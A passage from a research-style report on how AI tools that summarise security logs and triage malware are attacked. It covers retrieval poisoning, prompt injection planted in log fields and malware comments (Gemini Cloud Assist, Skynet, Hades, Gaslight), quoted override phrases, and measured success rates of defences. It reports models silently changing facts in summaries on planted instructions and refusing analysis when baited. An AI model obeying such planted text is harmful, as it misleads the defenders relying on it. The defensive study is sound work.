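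Their own attack, from November 2025, is subtler and has a much weaker effect. It targets a system that protects internet-connected devices such as cameras and sensors. A conventional classifier first identifies the type of attack in the network traffic. The system then looks up a short description of that attack and the specifications of the affected device, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking uses both to explain what happened and recommend countermeasures.

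Ikbarieh and colleagues replaced words in the descriptions with near-synonyms. They couldn't examine ChatGPT's inner workings, so they trained a smaller model, BERT, to match descriptions to attack types and used it as a stand-in. The program TextFooler identified the words that most affected BERT's classifications and replaced them until BERT misclassified the attack. Five substitutions, including "interfaces" for "ports", made BERT classify a description of port scanning (probing a computer for open entry points) as a search for known flaws.

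The researchers and eight language models graded ChatGPT's answers out of ten, before and after the change. The two test collections contain recorded traffic from different sets of devices.

| Traffic collection | Graded by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Language models | 9.85 | 9.23 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 |
| CICIoT2023 | Language models | 9.69 | 8.62 |
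| CICIoT2023 | Researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 |

In the port-scanning case, the altered description led ChatGPT to write about exposed interfaces and leave out a tool made specifically to detect port scans. It still recommended sensible defences. The prompt also gave it the correct attack name and the real traffic measurements, so the description was only one of several clues.

Ikbarieh and colleagues call the damage "measurable, albeit limited", but their study may overstate it. The human graders had designed the attack themselves. The altered descriptions also replaced the originals, whereas an attacker posting text on the internet would have to compete with correct descriptions for a place in the results. However, someone skimming the database would probably not recognise the word "interface" as sabotage.

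### Mistakes that need no attacker

Language models also misread honest reports, which makes manipulation harder to recognise. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) deliberately left attackers out of their study, *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 real reports, averaging about 3,000 words each, and asked the models to identify the hacking group, the campaign (the group plus the campaign's start date), the flaws the group exploited and how it got in.

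Without extra training or examples, the models found 87% to 90% of the exploited flaws, 72% to 77% of the campaigns and 74% to 83% of the methods. They also gave wrong answers, and only 53% of the methods GPT-4o listed were correct. Real reports often mention other groups and earlier attacks for comparison, and the models confused these with the report's main subject. Earlier studies reported better results, but many tested single sentences or paragraphs.

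Fine-tuning mostly made the results worse, although it helped Gemini identify attack methods. Mezzi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. For campaigns, the two differed by 25 percentage points on average, and by 48 after fine-tuning. Their complaint about inconsistency is less convincing for this task, since ten repeated runs changed the scores by at most two percentage points. All three models are now well behind the best available, so the exact error rates are out of date.

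*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, and sorted their failures into three kinds. The percentages are shares of all test cases, and one case can involve several failures.

| Kind of failure | Example | General-purpose models | Security agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model blames the malware QakBot because the traces look similar, but the real culprit is IcedID | 20% | 12% |
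| Contradictory knowledge | Two sources disagree, and the model links one incident to two different groups | 36% | 26% |
| Constrained generalisation | The model expects a tool that the attackers have stopped using | 34% | 31% |

Most of these are ordinary errors, but one subtype of spurious correlation involves traces that attackers have reused on purpose. For instance, a group might run its attack through a server that analysts associate with a rival. This subtype accounted for 2.8% of cases for general-purpose models and 0.9% for agents. On a separate task of recognising such "false flags", the best model's F1 score was only 0.68. Attackers can also publish a false report that contradicts another source, and the model then fails in the same way as it does when a source is merely wrong.

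A distorted summary therefore can't prove by itself that anyone manipulated it. Researchers can isolate the attacker's contribution by running the same task twice:

effect of the attack = P(error with the planted text) − P(error without it)

Ikbarieh and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their before-and-after grades. A security team investigating one bad summary can make the same comparison only if it has kept everything the tool read and can run the tool again.

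Poor design can also do more harm than a weak attack. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) describes three systems that write plans for finding traces of a hacking group. With a generic prompt, their plans for one case scored 6, 24 and 23 out of 100. Adding five rules, including one about staying faithful to the sources, raised the scores to 80, 79 and 78. No attacker was involved, and the improvement is much larger than the roughly one point in ten lost to the word-substitution attack, though the two studies graded different tasks.

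Staying faithful to the sources helps only when the sources are right, because a model can read a false report correctly and still repeat its false claims.

### Ranking reports by the support they attract

If neither people nor models can recognise a false report from its text, a defender can look at how it relates to other reports. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) borrowed this idea from PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. PageRank treats a link as a vote for the page it points to, and a vote from a page with many votes counts for more.

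Threat reports rarely link to each other in a usable way, so Jia and colleagues used a language model, Gemma 2, to infer the links. The software first picks pairs of documents on similar subjects. Gemma 2 then rates from 0 to 1 how far the later document continues or builds on the earlier one. That rating becomes the strength of an inferred citation from the newer document to the older one. An older report should get no credit from a newer report that contradicts it, even if the newer report mentions it by name.

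The authority *A* of a document *d* is

*A*(*d*) = (1 − β) ÷ *n* + β × the sum, over every document *c* that cites *d*, of *A*(*c*) × *w*(*c*,*d*) ÷ *W*(*c*)

where *n* is the number of documents, *w*(*c*,*d*) is the strength of the citation from *c* to *d*, and *W*(*c*) is the total strength of all the citations that *c* makes. With β set to 0.85, every document starts with a small equal share, 0.15 ÷ *n*, and the rest comes from the documents that cite it. Each of those divides its vote among everything it cites.

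Older documents have had more time to collect citations, so AuthRank reduces their scores once they pass a chosen age. If a document is *m* months past that age, its score becomes

*A*(*d*) × (1 − 0.01*m*)

and it reaches zero after 100 months. The software then adds the average score of the author's earlier documents and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

To select five passages for the model, the software first finds the ten most similar to the question, then keeps the five with the highest authority. A single weighted total of similarity and authority might let a famous but irrelevant document displace a useful one. The model also sees each score, with instructions to give more weight to authoritative sources.

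Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a general collection of questions and answers, with one to five poisoned documents per question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. MS MARCO has no dates or authors, so this gain comes from the inferred citations alone.

Their threat-intelligence test was much smaller, with about 300 excerpts and five questions. For each question they planted ten passages supporting a false answer.

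| Question | Correct answer | Planted answer | Best genuine score | Best poisoned score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind Cozy Bear? | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| What kind of organisation is Fancy Bear? | State-sponsored | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
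| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Crime | Testing companies' security for them | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A criminal group | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

In the fourth case, the first pass retrieved only poisoned passages, so the second pass had no clean passages to rank above them. The model declined to answer because the passages scored low. This is much better than repeating the lie, but an attacker who only wants to keep analysts from learning about Scattered Spider still succeeds.

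The model answered four out of five questions correctly with AuthRank, but Jia and colleagues do not report how it would have answered them without AuthRank. These groups are famous, and a language model may well have learned in training that analysts link Cozy Bear to Russia. The MS MARCO test is better evidence because it included an undefended comparison.

### New threats and informed attackers

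Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the authority score. This is a generous assumption for a published method, and the formula suggests an obvious way around it. Suppose an attacker posts one false report and later posts twenty follow-ups that cite only that report. Each follow-up has the minimum authority, 0.15 ÷ *n*, and passes on 85% of it. The false report's authority is then

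(0.15 ÷ *n*) × (1 + 0.85 × 20) = 18 × (0.15 ÷ *n*)

or eighteen times the minimum. In practice Gemma would probably link some of the follow-ups to genuine reports as well, which would weaken the effect. It can also make mistakes in the attacker's favour. The researchers noticed wrong links between clean and malicious documents, largely because the malicious ones contained many true statements.

They list this "authority farming" among the attacks they have not yet tested, along with impersonating a trusted author. The remedies they suggest are to start the scores from a small set of verified authors or to require several authors to agree. *TRIS* (2026), another defence against poisoned documents in RAG systems, does include tests with an adversary that adapts to it. Any defence of this kind needs such a test, for the same reason that Polygraph needed testing on deliberate noise and not only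 on accidental noise.

New threats are harder to handle because honest and planted first reports both have no citations yet, so the formula gives each exactly 0.15 ÷ *n*. Only the author's record can distinguish them, and an independent researcher who discovers something important may not have one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure how often AuthRank would suppress a genuine discovery.

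In the paper's last experiment, an attacker plans to use a new web domain for malware and first publishes a blog post claiming that an investigation found the domain harmless and advising readers to suppress alerts about it. Nobody else has written about the domain. Without AuthRank, the model relied on the post and labelled the domain benign. With AuthRank, it gave a "don't know" answer, which would at least leave the analyst free to investigate. But AuthRank would have given a similarly low score to a truthful warning about the same domain from an unknown researcher.

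### Planted evidence in real cases

Few confirmed attacks of this kind are on public record. Shafee and colleagues say that organisations seldom disclose them. As the nearest common example, they cite a cruder practice in which criminals announce a huge data theft that never happened, or offer old stolen data as new. News sites and intelligence feeds then repeat the claim before anyone checks it.

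The antivirus industry was complaining about planted files before 2018. Batchelder and Jia told colleagues in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (October 2013) that antivirus companies were receiving thousands of specially crafted files every month. Some probed the companies' automatic analysis for weak points, while others poisoned the data. Because the companies shared samples, a bad file that fooled one could spread to the rest.

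A later case involved VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload a suspicious file to have it checked by many antivirus products. According to AVID (2023), a database of failures in AI systems, McAfee's threat researchers noticed an odd set of samples from one family of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment). Someone had used a program called metame to rewrite one file into many variants. Not all of them could run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family. According to the original case study, reported by McAfee's Christiaan Beek, the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to recognise the family.

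Ranade and colleagues say McAfee demonstrated this attack, but according to the case study, an unnamed outsider uploaded the files. Neither the case study nor AVID establishes the uploader's motive. Flagging a broken file does no direct harm, so any damage would come from what the models learned from thousands of useless examples. Nobody has published a measurement of that effect.

The forged scans against Tor in 2024 had clearer consequences. Tor hides who is talking to whom by passing internet traffic through several volunteer-run servers, called relays. From 20 October, companies hosting relays received complaints that the relays were scanning other people's computers. *Defending the Tor network* by gus (2024), the Tor Project's account, explains that an attacker had sent connection requests with the relays' addresses forged as the sender. Security systems at the receiving end logged the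 requests and sent automated complaints to the hosting companies.

Some hosting companies suspended or blocked the servers. According to gus, the outages were temporary and limited to a few relays, and Tor's users noticed nothing. But many volunteers had to argue with their providers to get their accounts back. Investigators found the source, which was shut down on 7 November. One relay operator replied on the project's mailing list that forged packets were still arriving after the announcement.

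As far as anyone has reported, no language model was involved in this. It closely resembles the misuse of false alarms that Patton, Yurcik and Doss described in 2001, in which one organisation appears to be attacking another. The receiving systems correctly logged the arrival of packets with that address, but software and hosting companies then wrongly treated the forged address as proof of who had sent them.

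The complaints also claimed more than the evidence supported. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) says that the notices alleged many failed attempts to log in through SSH, a common way to control a server remotely, although most of the relays had sent no SSH traffic. A forged connection request can't lead to a login attempt, because the reply goes to the real owner of the address and the handshake is never completed. If the receiving systems had seen only forged requests, then single connection requests were misreported as password guessing somewhere between the log and the complaint.

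## Instructions hidden in logs and malware, 2023 to 2026

Indirect prompt injection lets an attacker mislead a language model with written instructions, rather than with a false address as in the forged scans against Tor. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named the technique in *Not what you've signed up for* and used instructions planted in material such as web pages to steer Microsoft's Bing Chat and several test applications built on GPT-4. None of these was a security tool, but at the end of 2024 researchers began trying the technique on models that summarise logs, and malware authors soon did the same.

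### A phishing link in a Google log summary

Gemini Cloud Assist is Google's AI assistant for organisations that run their systems on Google Cloud. Users can press a button to have Gemini explain a log entry. The security company Tenable noticed that Gemini worked from the raw log text, which may include words that outsiders wrote.

To test this, Tenable's researchers set up a small web program on Google's cloud as a mock victim. They sent it a request with instructions in the browser-name field, where the bedding shop's attacker put the forged staff note. Google's logging service stored the request. Acting as the defender, the researchers then asked Gemini to explain the log entry. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, the explanation included the attacker's message and a phishing link, which leads to a fake page that collects passwords. The user could see the planted text only by clicking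 for more details.

Brackets and quotation marks separated the fields in the log entry. Tenable began the planted text with characters that seemed to close the browser-name field, so that Gemini would not read the rest as part of the browser name. This resembles classical log injection, but the usual remedy relies on a program that follows the format strictly to keep the fields apart. It may not work here because a language model reads the punctuation as more text.

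A general question from the defender, such as why an app fails for some customers, could make Gemini fetch the poisoned entry even if the defender had never opened it. The attacker needed no account and could have sent the same request to the public services of many Google customers at once.

Tenable also suggested a worse attack, in which the planted text makes Gemini look up information about the victim's systems and put the results into the address of a link. Clicking the link would send the results to the attacker. Tenable thought this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to look up that information, but the attack it demonstrated was the phishing link.

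Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium. According to its timeline, Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, Google confirmed it two weeks later, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. The finding got wider attention on 30 September, when SiliconANGLE (2025) covered it along with two other Gemini flaws.

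To fix this, Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. That makes phishing harder, but it does not stop the model from following planted instructions. The forged note in the bedding shop example contains no link, so this change would not affect it. Google may have made other changes that the advisory does not list.

### False addresses in three log summaries

Tom Neaves, a consultant at SpiderLabs, tested whether planted text could change the facts in a summary. SpiderLabs was the research team of Trustwave, a security company now part of LevelBlue. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three tests, each with a different, unnamed language model. Neaves gave the model a log entry and a short instruction to help SOC analysts by summarising logs. Each time, the planted text told the model to change a detail without mentioning the change.

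| Log | Where the planted text was | What the summary got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Browser name | The visitor's network address |
| SSH server | Username in a failed login | The sender's network address |
| Windows computer | Username and domain in a failed login | The sender's network address and the computer's name |

All three models followed the instruction. An attacker doesn't need a valid account for any of these attacks, because the server records the username even when the login fails. In the web server test, the instruction also worked when placed in the requested URL, which anyone can type into a browser.

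The models also left the instruction out of their summaries. The web summary gave an ordinary browser name, and the SSH summary gave the username as "root", the usual name of the main administrator account. An analyst would have had to open the original entry to notice anything wrong.

In the Windows test, the attacker wanted a payroll computer to look compromised so that analysts would investigate it while the real attack continued elsewhere. The summary named the payroll computer as the source. It then built on that error by recommending a check of the false address for signs of a recent compromise, although the planted text had not asked for any recommendation.

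Neaves writes that an attacker could hide attacks altogether in this way, but all three published summaries still report the event, with some details changed. The results include only one response per log entry, so they give no success rate, and Neaves used a homemade prompt rather than a commercial SIEM assistant. The tests provide good evidence that the attack is possible but little evidence of how often it would work against a product with safeguards.

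### Microsoft's decision on the Windows log

Neaves held back the Windows test in September 2025 while the vendor considered it. On 29 January 2026, LevelBlue published the details and named the vendor as Microsoft. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, the documentation Neaves consulted gave a 20-character limit for Windows usernames, so Neaves expected an instruction to be a tight fit even across two such fields. But when Neaves put 120 characters into each field, the Windows log recorded all 240.

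Neaves reported the length of the fields to Microsoft in case the company had overlooked it. Microsoft's security response team decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. Because the report was about field length, the decision doesn't show how Microsoft would treat a planted instruction that misled one of its own AI products.

There is a reasonable case against limiting the length of these fields. A log of failed logins should record what the visitor typed, and shortening it could destroy evidence of an attack. A limit in Windows would also not affect the browser-name field, which has no maximum length under the web standard Neaves cites. But a 20-character limit would have stopped this instruction, and without one, anyone who builds an AI tool that reads Windows logs has to handle the long fields.

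### A password thief left out of a summary

A demonstration by the incident-response company Sygnia came closer to hiding an attack. Nakajima (2026) describes it briefly in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk for the Black Hat Asia conference. The log contained a command in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, that would download Mimikatz, a well-known program for stealing passwords. The command was followed by several comments, which the computer skips when it runs a script. These described the situation as a security exercise and included an instruction for the model to write a summary that ignored the obvious signs of Mimikatz.

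Nakajima says Sygnia manipulated the summary, but does not name the product or mention any fix by its vendor. The attacker in this example must already be able to run commands on one of the victim's computers, whereas Tenable and Neaves only needed to send a request from outside.

According to the planted comments, the analyst sees the raw log next to the summary. Anyone who compared the two would find Mimikatz in the log but not in the summary. The attack therefore works only if the analyst trusts the summary enough not to check the log, which is likely if the tool is meant to save reading time.

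### Malware that asks for a clean verdict

Malware gives an attacker more room for hidden instructions than a log does, because the attacker controls the whole file instead of a few fields. Security teams increasingly use software that extracts readable text from a suspicious file and sends it to a language model, which labels the file or answers an analyst's questions about it. Malware authors can put instructions for the model in that text without affecting how their program runs.

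In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the file that told any AI model to forget its instructions, behave like a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which both ignored the request and continued the analysis.

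Skynet was probably not ready for use. It prepared resources that it never used, and it printed the files it collected to the screen without sending them to anyone. Check Point could only guess why the author had included the message, and its guesses included curiosity and a personal statement.

Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls Skynet the first documented case of malware that uses prompt injection to avoid detection by AI. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a later study from Cisco's research group Talos, traces the practice to an older example called FRUITSHELL. This short PowerShell script gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment written to persuade AI models that they need not analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, though nothing in the script does so. Fetterman's collection of such malware begins in January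 2025.

Google's threat intelligence group reported FRUITSHELL in active use. Fetterman also found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different attackers, all within 15 months of FRUITSHELL's first upload to VirusTotal. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so the attackers had apparently copied only the comment. The copying is weak evidence that the comment works, because the comment is easy to paste in and doesn't change what the script does, so an attacker might include it just in case it works.

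### Malware that asks for no verdict

By the summer of 2026, several samples were trying to stop the model from finishing its analysis. Seymour's poster calls this "denial of analysis".

The Hades campaign put malicious code into packages on PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to SC Media, the affected packages included genuine tools for biology research as well as fakes with names similar to those of popular packages. The security company Socket found that the malicious code opened with a request for help in making biological and nuclear weapons. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, so a model that reads the file from the top may stop before it reaches the malware.

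Press reports made this sound more effective than Socket did. The headline of Ferreira's *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (2026) says that scanners skip the malicious code. Socket's description, quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), limits the risk to "weak pipelines" that feed the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Socket adds that conventional detection methods still work. In at least one test by researchers, according to Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), one of Anthropic's Claude models stopped analysing the file. This shows that the text can work on a model, but not that a scanner in daily use let the packages through.

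The same month, *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, described a more elaborate attempt. Gaslight is malware for Apple computers that can copy browser data and the file that stores the user's passwords, and lets its operator run commands remotely. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea, partly because Apple's built-in malware scanner detects it under a name SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity.

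Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages. Some report that the AI tool's session has expired or that it has run out of memory or disk space. Others report repeated failures or warn of security flaws that don't exist. The messages sit between markers that imitate those an AI tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file it is examining. A model that mistook the messages for its own system's would respond as if something had broken, and stop the analysis or cut it short.

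SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and did not report testing the messages on an AI tool. As of 23 June, the conventional scanners on VirusTotal had not flagged Gaslight, but the fake messages probably don't explain this, because such scanners don't follow written instructions.

Infosecurity Magazine's later article on Gaslight, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, describes only what the messages were designed to do. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, goes further and states that they caused AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis and so contributed to harm. SentinelLABS reported neither these effects nor any harm. The OECD entry summarised a threat report wrongly without any interference from an attacker, as also happened in the tests by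 Mezzi and colleagues.

The clearest use in a real attack came to light in August. ESET, another security company, found a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a malicious script. A Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 had used the script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to bring in more malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that UAC-0099 has passed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

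ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and thinks the group was planning for the possibility that the target's defences included an AI system. The group checked for other analysis tools in recent attacks, which supports this. But adding a comment takes so little effort that it is weak evidence of what this target used, and ESET does not report that any AI tool refused to examine the script.

An attacker can also try to stop the analysis by making the input too long. ESET mentions a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that repeated one agreeable sentence tens of thousands of times before the malicious part. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the attacker presumably hoped the repeated sentence would fill that limit.

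### Why a refusal can be as useful as a lie

To get a false verdict, the attacker must make the model abandon its task and write something that the rest of the file contradicts. A refusal is often easier to get, because the developer has already trained the model to refuse certain requests. Planted text on a forbidden subject may be enough to cause a refusal, even if the model does not mistake the text for its operator's instructions, so training a model to ignore instructions in its data might not prevent one.

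The two results also look different to the defender. A false verdict closes the case, and the record shows a completed analysis with the wrong answer. A refusal leaves a gap where the answer should be. The damage then depends on what the surrounding software does with a file that has no verdict:

P(file gets through) = P(false clean verdict) + P(no verdict) × P(software treats no verdict as clean)

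In an invented example that ignores ordinary mistakes, planted text makes the model call a malicious file clean 2% of the time and refuse to answer 30% of the time. If the software lets through every file that the model has not called malicious, 32% of these files get through. If it sends refusals to a person, only 2% get through, plus any that the person misses.

The second design is much safer, but it lets the attacker flood analysts with alerts. Out of 1,000 such files, about 300 would reach their queue. These would be unusually easy cases, though, because a legitimate installation script has no reason to contain questions about nuclear weapons. A team could treat the refusal itself as a warning sign. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks and that no single model be able to declare code safe.

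Attackers can pursue both aims. ESET notes that StepSecurity, another security company, found a different message in the Hades campaign that told any AI model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

### Who has been misled so far

Planted text can mislead models in tests, and real attackers have used it, but there is much less evidence that it has helped them. The table compares the samples that researchers described in most detail.

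| Sample | What the text sought | Result in a published test | Use in a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, June 2025 | A false verdict | Failed against o3 and GPT-4.1 | None reported |
| Hades, June 2026 | A refusal, and in another message a false verdict | A Claude model stopped its analysis | Yes, in public software packages |
| Gaslight, June 2026 | An aborted or refused analysis | No test reported | No victim named |
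| GuardBreaker, August 2026 | A refusal | No test reported | Yes, against a target in Ukraine |

None of these reports identifies a defender whose AI tool was misled by the text. Neither do the log demonstrations, in which the researchers acted as both attacker and victim.

Fetterman's study, from October 2026, is broader, covering 84 samples from four malware families collected up to July 2026. In Cisco's tests, the most successful techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, so a typical attempt probably does worse. Even so, the method is worthwhile for an attacker because the comment takes only seconds to paste in. Controlled tests on logs, also from 2026, show in more detail which tasks and models are at risk.

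The lack of known victims is limited evidence that these attacks have not succeeded, because researchers can only study samples that somebody noticed, and a file that an AI tool has wrongly cleared is less likely to reach them. A company that later discovers the intrusion may never learn that a comment in a script affected the tool's answer, and may not publish that finding if it does. However, conventional scanners and human analysts check many of the same files, so misleading the AI tool will often not be enough for an attack to succeed.

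Fetterman argues that defenders have one lasting advantage, which is that they can always detect planted text because it must be in plain language for the model to read it. This is true of the FRUITSHELL comment, which a simple text search would find in all nine of the other scripts. But defenders can read planted text without recognising it as an attack. A search for requests to ignore instructions would miss a comment saying that the script belongs to the company's own security scanner, and a legitimate script might contain the same comment.

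## Measuring attacks on triage labels and incident summaries, 2026

Malware samples show that attackers plant text aimed at AI tools, but they don't show how often it works. To measure that, researchers build logs with known correct answers, add such text and check the model's output. They then calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the text has the effect the attacker intended. In three studies of tools that label or summarise logs, the rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and the wording.

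### Labels resist commands but not false authority

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang published tests of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They wrote a program that generated log entries for six kinds of malicious activity, including SQL injection and logins with stolen passwords. Each test used 200 entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The program planted text in every malicious entry, in one field that an attacker could write to.

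The text came in four types. An override command tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and call the entry benign. A false claim of authority is written as a note from a SOC administrator or team lead, like the forged staff note in the bedding shop example. Forged structure imitates the marker that ends a log entry and adds a fake verdict after it, as if the analysis were already finished. A disguised command looks like encoded data, which may get it past software that searches for suspicious words.

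With no defences, override commands and disguised commands never made the model label a malicious entry benign. Forged structure worked on 17% of the 120 malicious entries, and false authority worked on 68%, or about 82.

Pandey and Bhujang think the override commands failed because developers train models to resist that well-known wording. A false claim of authority gives the model a reason to answer the question wrongly without abandoning its task, and the model weighs that reason more heavily than the signs of an attack in the same entry.

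The disguised commands failed in every test, which makes them a rough control. GPT-4o-mini nearly always detected these attacks when the planted text had no effect, so nearly all of the 68% must come from the false notes rather than ordinary mistakes.

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple program that used earlier research on prompt injection to predict the model's answers. It predicted that override commands would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling test, but the actual rate was 0%, so anyone relying on that research would have prepared for the wrong attack.

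### Summaries that leave the attack out

When the same model wrote summaries, forged structure became the most effective attack. It distorted 96% of the summaries of malicious entries, compared with 49% for false authority and 7% for override commands. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as distorted if it followed the planted instruction, left out the attack or described the entry as harmless despite contrary evidence in the log.

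By their count, none of the summaries distorted by forged structure contained an explicit "benign" label. A model that chooses a label must commit to an answer about the evidence, whereas a model that writes a summary can also mislead the reader by leaving out the attack or describing it mildly. The forged ending probably helps the attack by making the entry look like a closed case, so that the model reports the supposed outcome.

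A SOC that monitors its AI tool by looking for serious alerts the tool labelled benign would have found none of the roughly 115 summaries distorted by forged structure, and about 8 of the 59 distorted by false authority. To find the rest, it would have to compare each summary with the original alerts and check that every serious alert is included and still presented as serious.

The count of explicit labels seems to have been narrow. In the one distorted summary that Pandey and Bhujang print, the model wrote that the entry "has been classified as benign", although they report no benign labels for this attack. Searching for the word "benign" might catch some summaries that their count missed, but not those that omit the attack.

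GPT-4o-mini also processed one log entry at a time, whereas a real tool may condense hundreds into a paragraph. In a long log, more text surrounds a planted line, which should make the attack harder. But a daily summary leaves out most entries, so one more omission is easier to cause and harder to notice. The 96% figure could therefore be too high or too low for such a summary.

On the third task, recommending a response, forged structure succeeded 39% of the time and false authority 34%. These rates are lower, but each success produced a recommendation against acting on a real attack.

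### Four simple defences

Pandey and Bhujang ran every test with each of four ways of handling the log. With no defence, the software listed the fields and their values. "Marked fields" put tags around each value and added a note to the model that the values were untrusted data. "Filtered" did the same and replaced suspicious phrases before the values reached the model. "Restricted output" used the marked fields without the filter, and limited the model's answer to a few fixed labels or sentences.

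The table gives the attack success rate for each combination. It leaves out the disguised commands, which never worked.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Marked fields | Filtered | Restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Override command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Override command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
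| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Override command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error at 7 to 9 percentage points for the main results, so many of the small differences may be due to chance. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 120 entries came from a few templates and resemble each other.

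Marking the fields helped most against false authority in the labelling task. It helped much less with summaries, where forged structure still worked three times out of four. This fits David C's warning about the limits of such markers.

Restricting the output raised the success rate of false-authority attacks on labelling from 15% to 33%, although the model received the same marked fields. This increase is hard to explain. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having few possible answers makes the model defer more to the forged note, but they did not test this, and a labelling task already limits the model to a few answers.

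Averaged over all tasks and all four types of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with filtering and 11.8% with restricted output. These averages make the defences look better than they are, because they assume an attacker who picks a type of text at random and so makes half the attempts with types that rarely or never work. An attacker who has read the paper would use the most effective type for each task. Their average success rate, calculated from the table, is 68% with no defence, 43% with marked fields, 26% with filtering and 30% with restricted output. Against this attacker, restricted output no longer looks better than filtering, though the two are too close to rank.

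Nobody knows from these tests how filtering and restricted output would perform together, since Pandey and Bhujang never combined them.

### LogInject and text split between entries

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested several defences at once. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which one fifth (2,569) contain planted text. The attacks have four aims: to hide malicious activity, create a false alarm, leak information and take over the model's output. Karanjai and colleagues call the technique "passive" prompt injection because the text stays in storage until the model reads it in response to an analyst's question.

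The tests covered three models, described in the abstract only as "production" models. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. The average combines all four attack aims, so a SOC that worries mainly about hidden attacks can't take it as the success rate for concealment. It may be easier to make a model raise a false alarm than to make it ignore a real intrusion.

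Many filters check one log entry at a time. To get past them, Karanjai and colleagues split the planted text into fragments and put each in a different entry. No single entry looks like an instruction, but a model that reads the entries together can reassemble the text. This attack succeeded 76.4% of the time, only seven percentage points below the average for whole texts.

One layer of defence filtered the input, a second strengthened the model's instructions, and a third checked the output before anyone used it. Together they cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. These figures match a starting success rate of 88.2%, not 83.4%, so the 8.4% probably describes the worst case and the average may be slightly lower.

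An attacker can send many requests, so even 8.4% is not negligible. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 58% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.084)¹⁰ = 0.58

Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. The calculation also suits creating a false alarm, where one success is enough, better than hiding an intrusion, where the attacker may have to mislead the model about every alert the intrusion sets off.

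### Retrieval times compliance

The Emerging Evaluations Project measured how much an attacker depends on retrieval. It ran its RAG tool for summarising logs on five small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 Mini). The researchers asked each model to summarise any login anomalies or directory traversal attempts, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the folder a website is meant to serve.

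An attack counted as successful if the planted instruction got the attacker's email address into the summary as a contact for the incident. Overall, this happened in 362 of 2,250 trials, or 16.1%.

For such a tool, the success rate is the product of two chances:

P(success) = P(software retrieves the planted text) × P(model follows it once retrieved)

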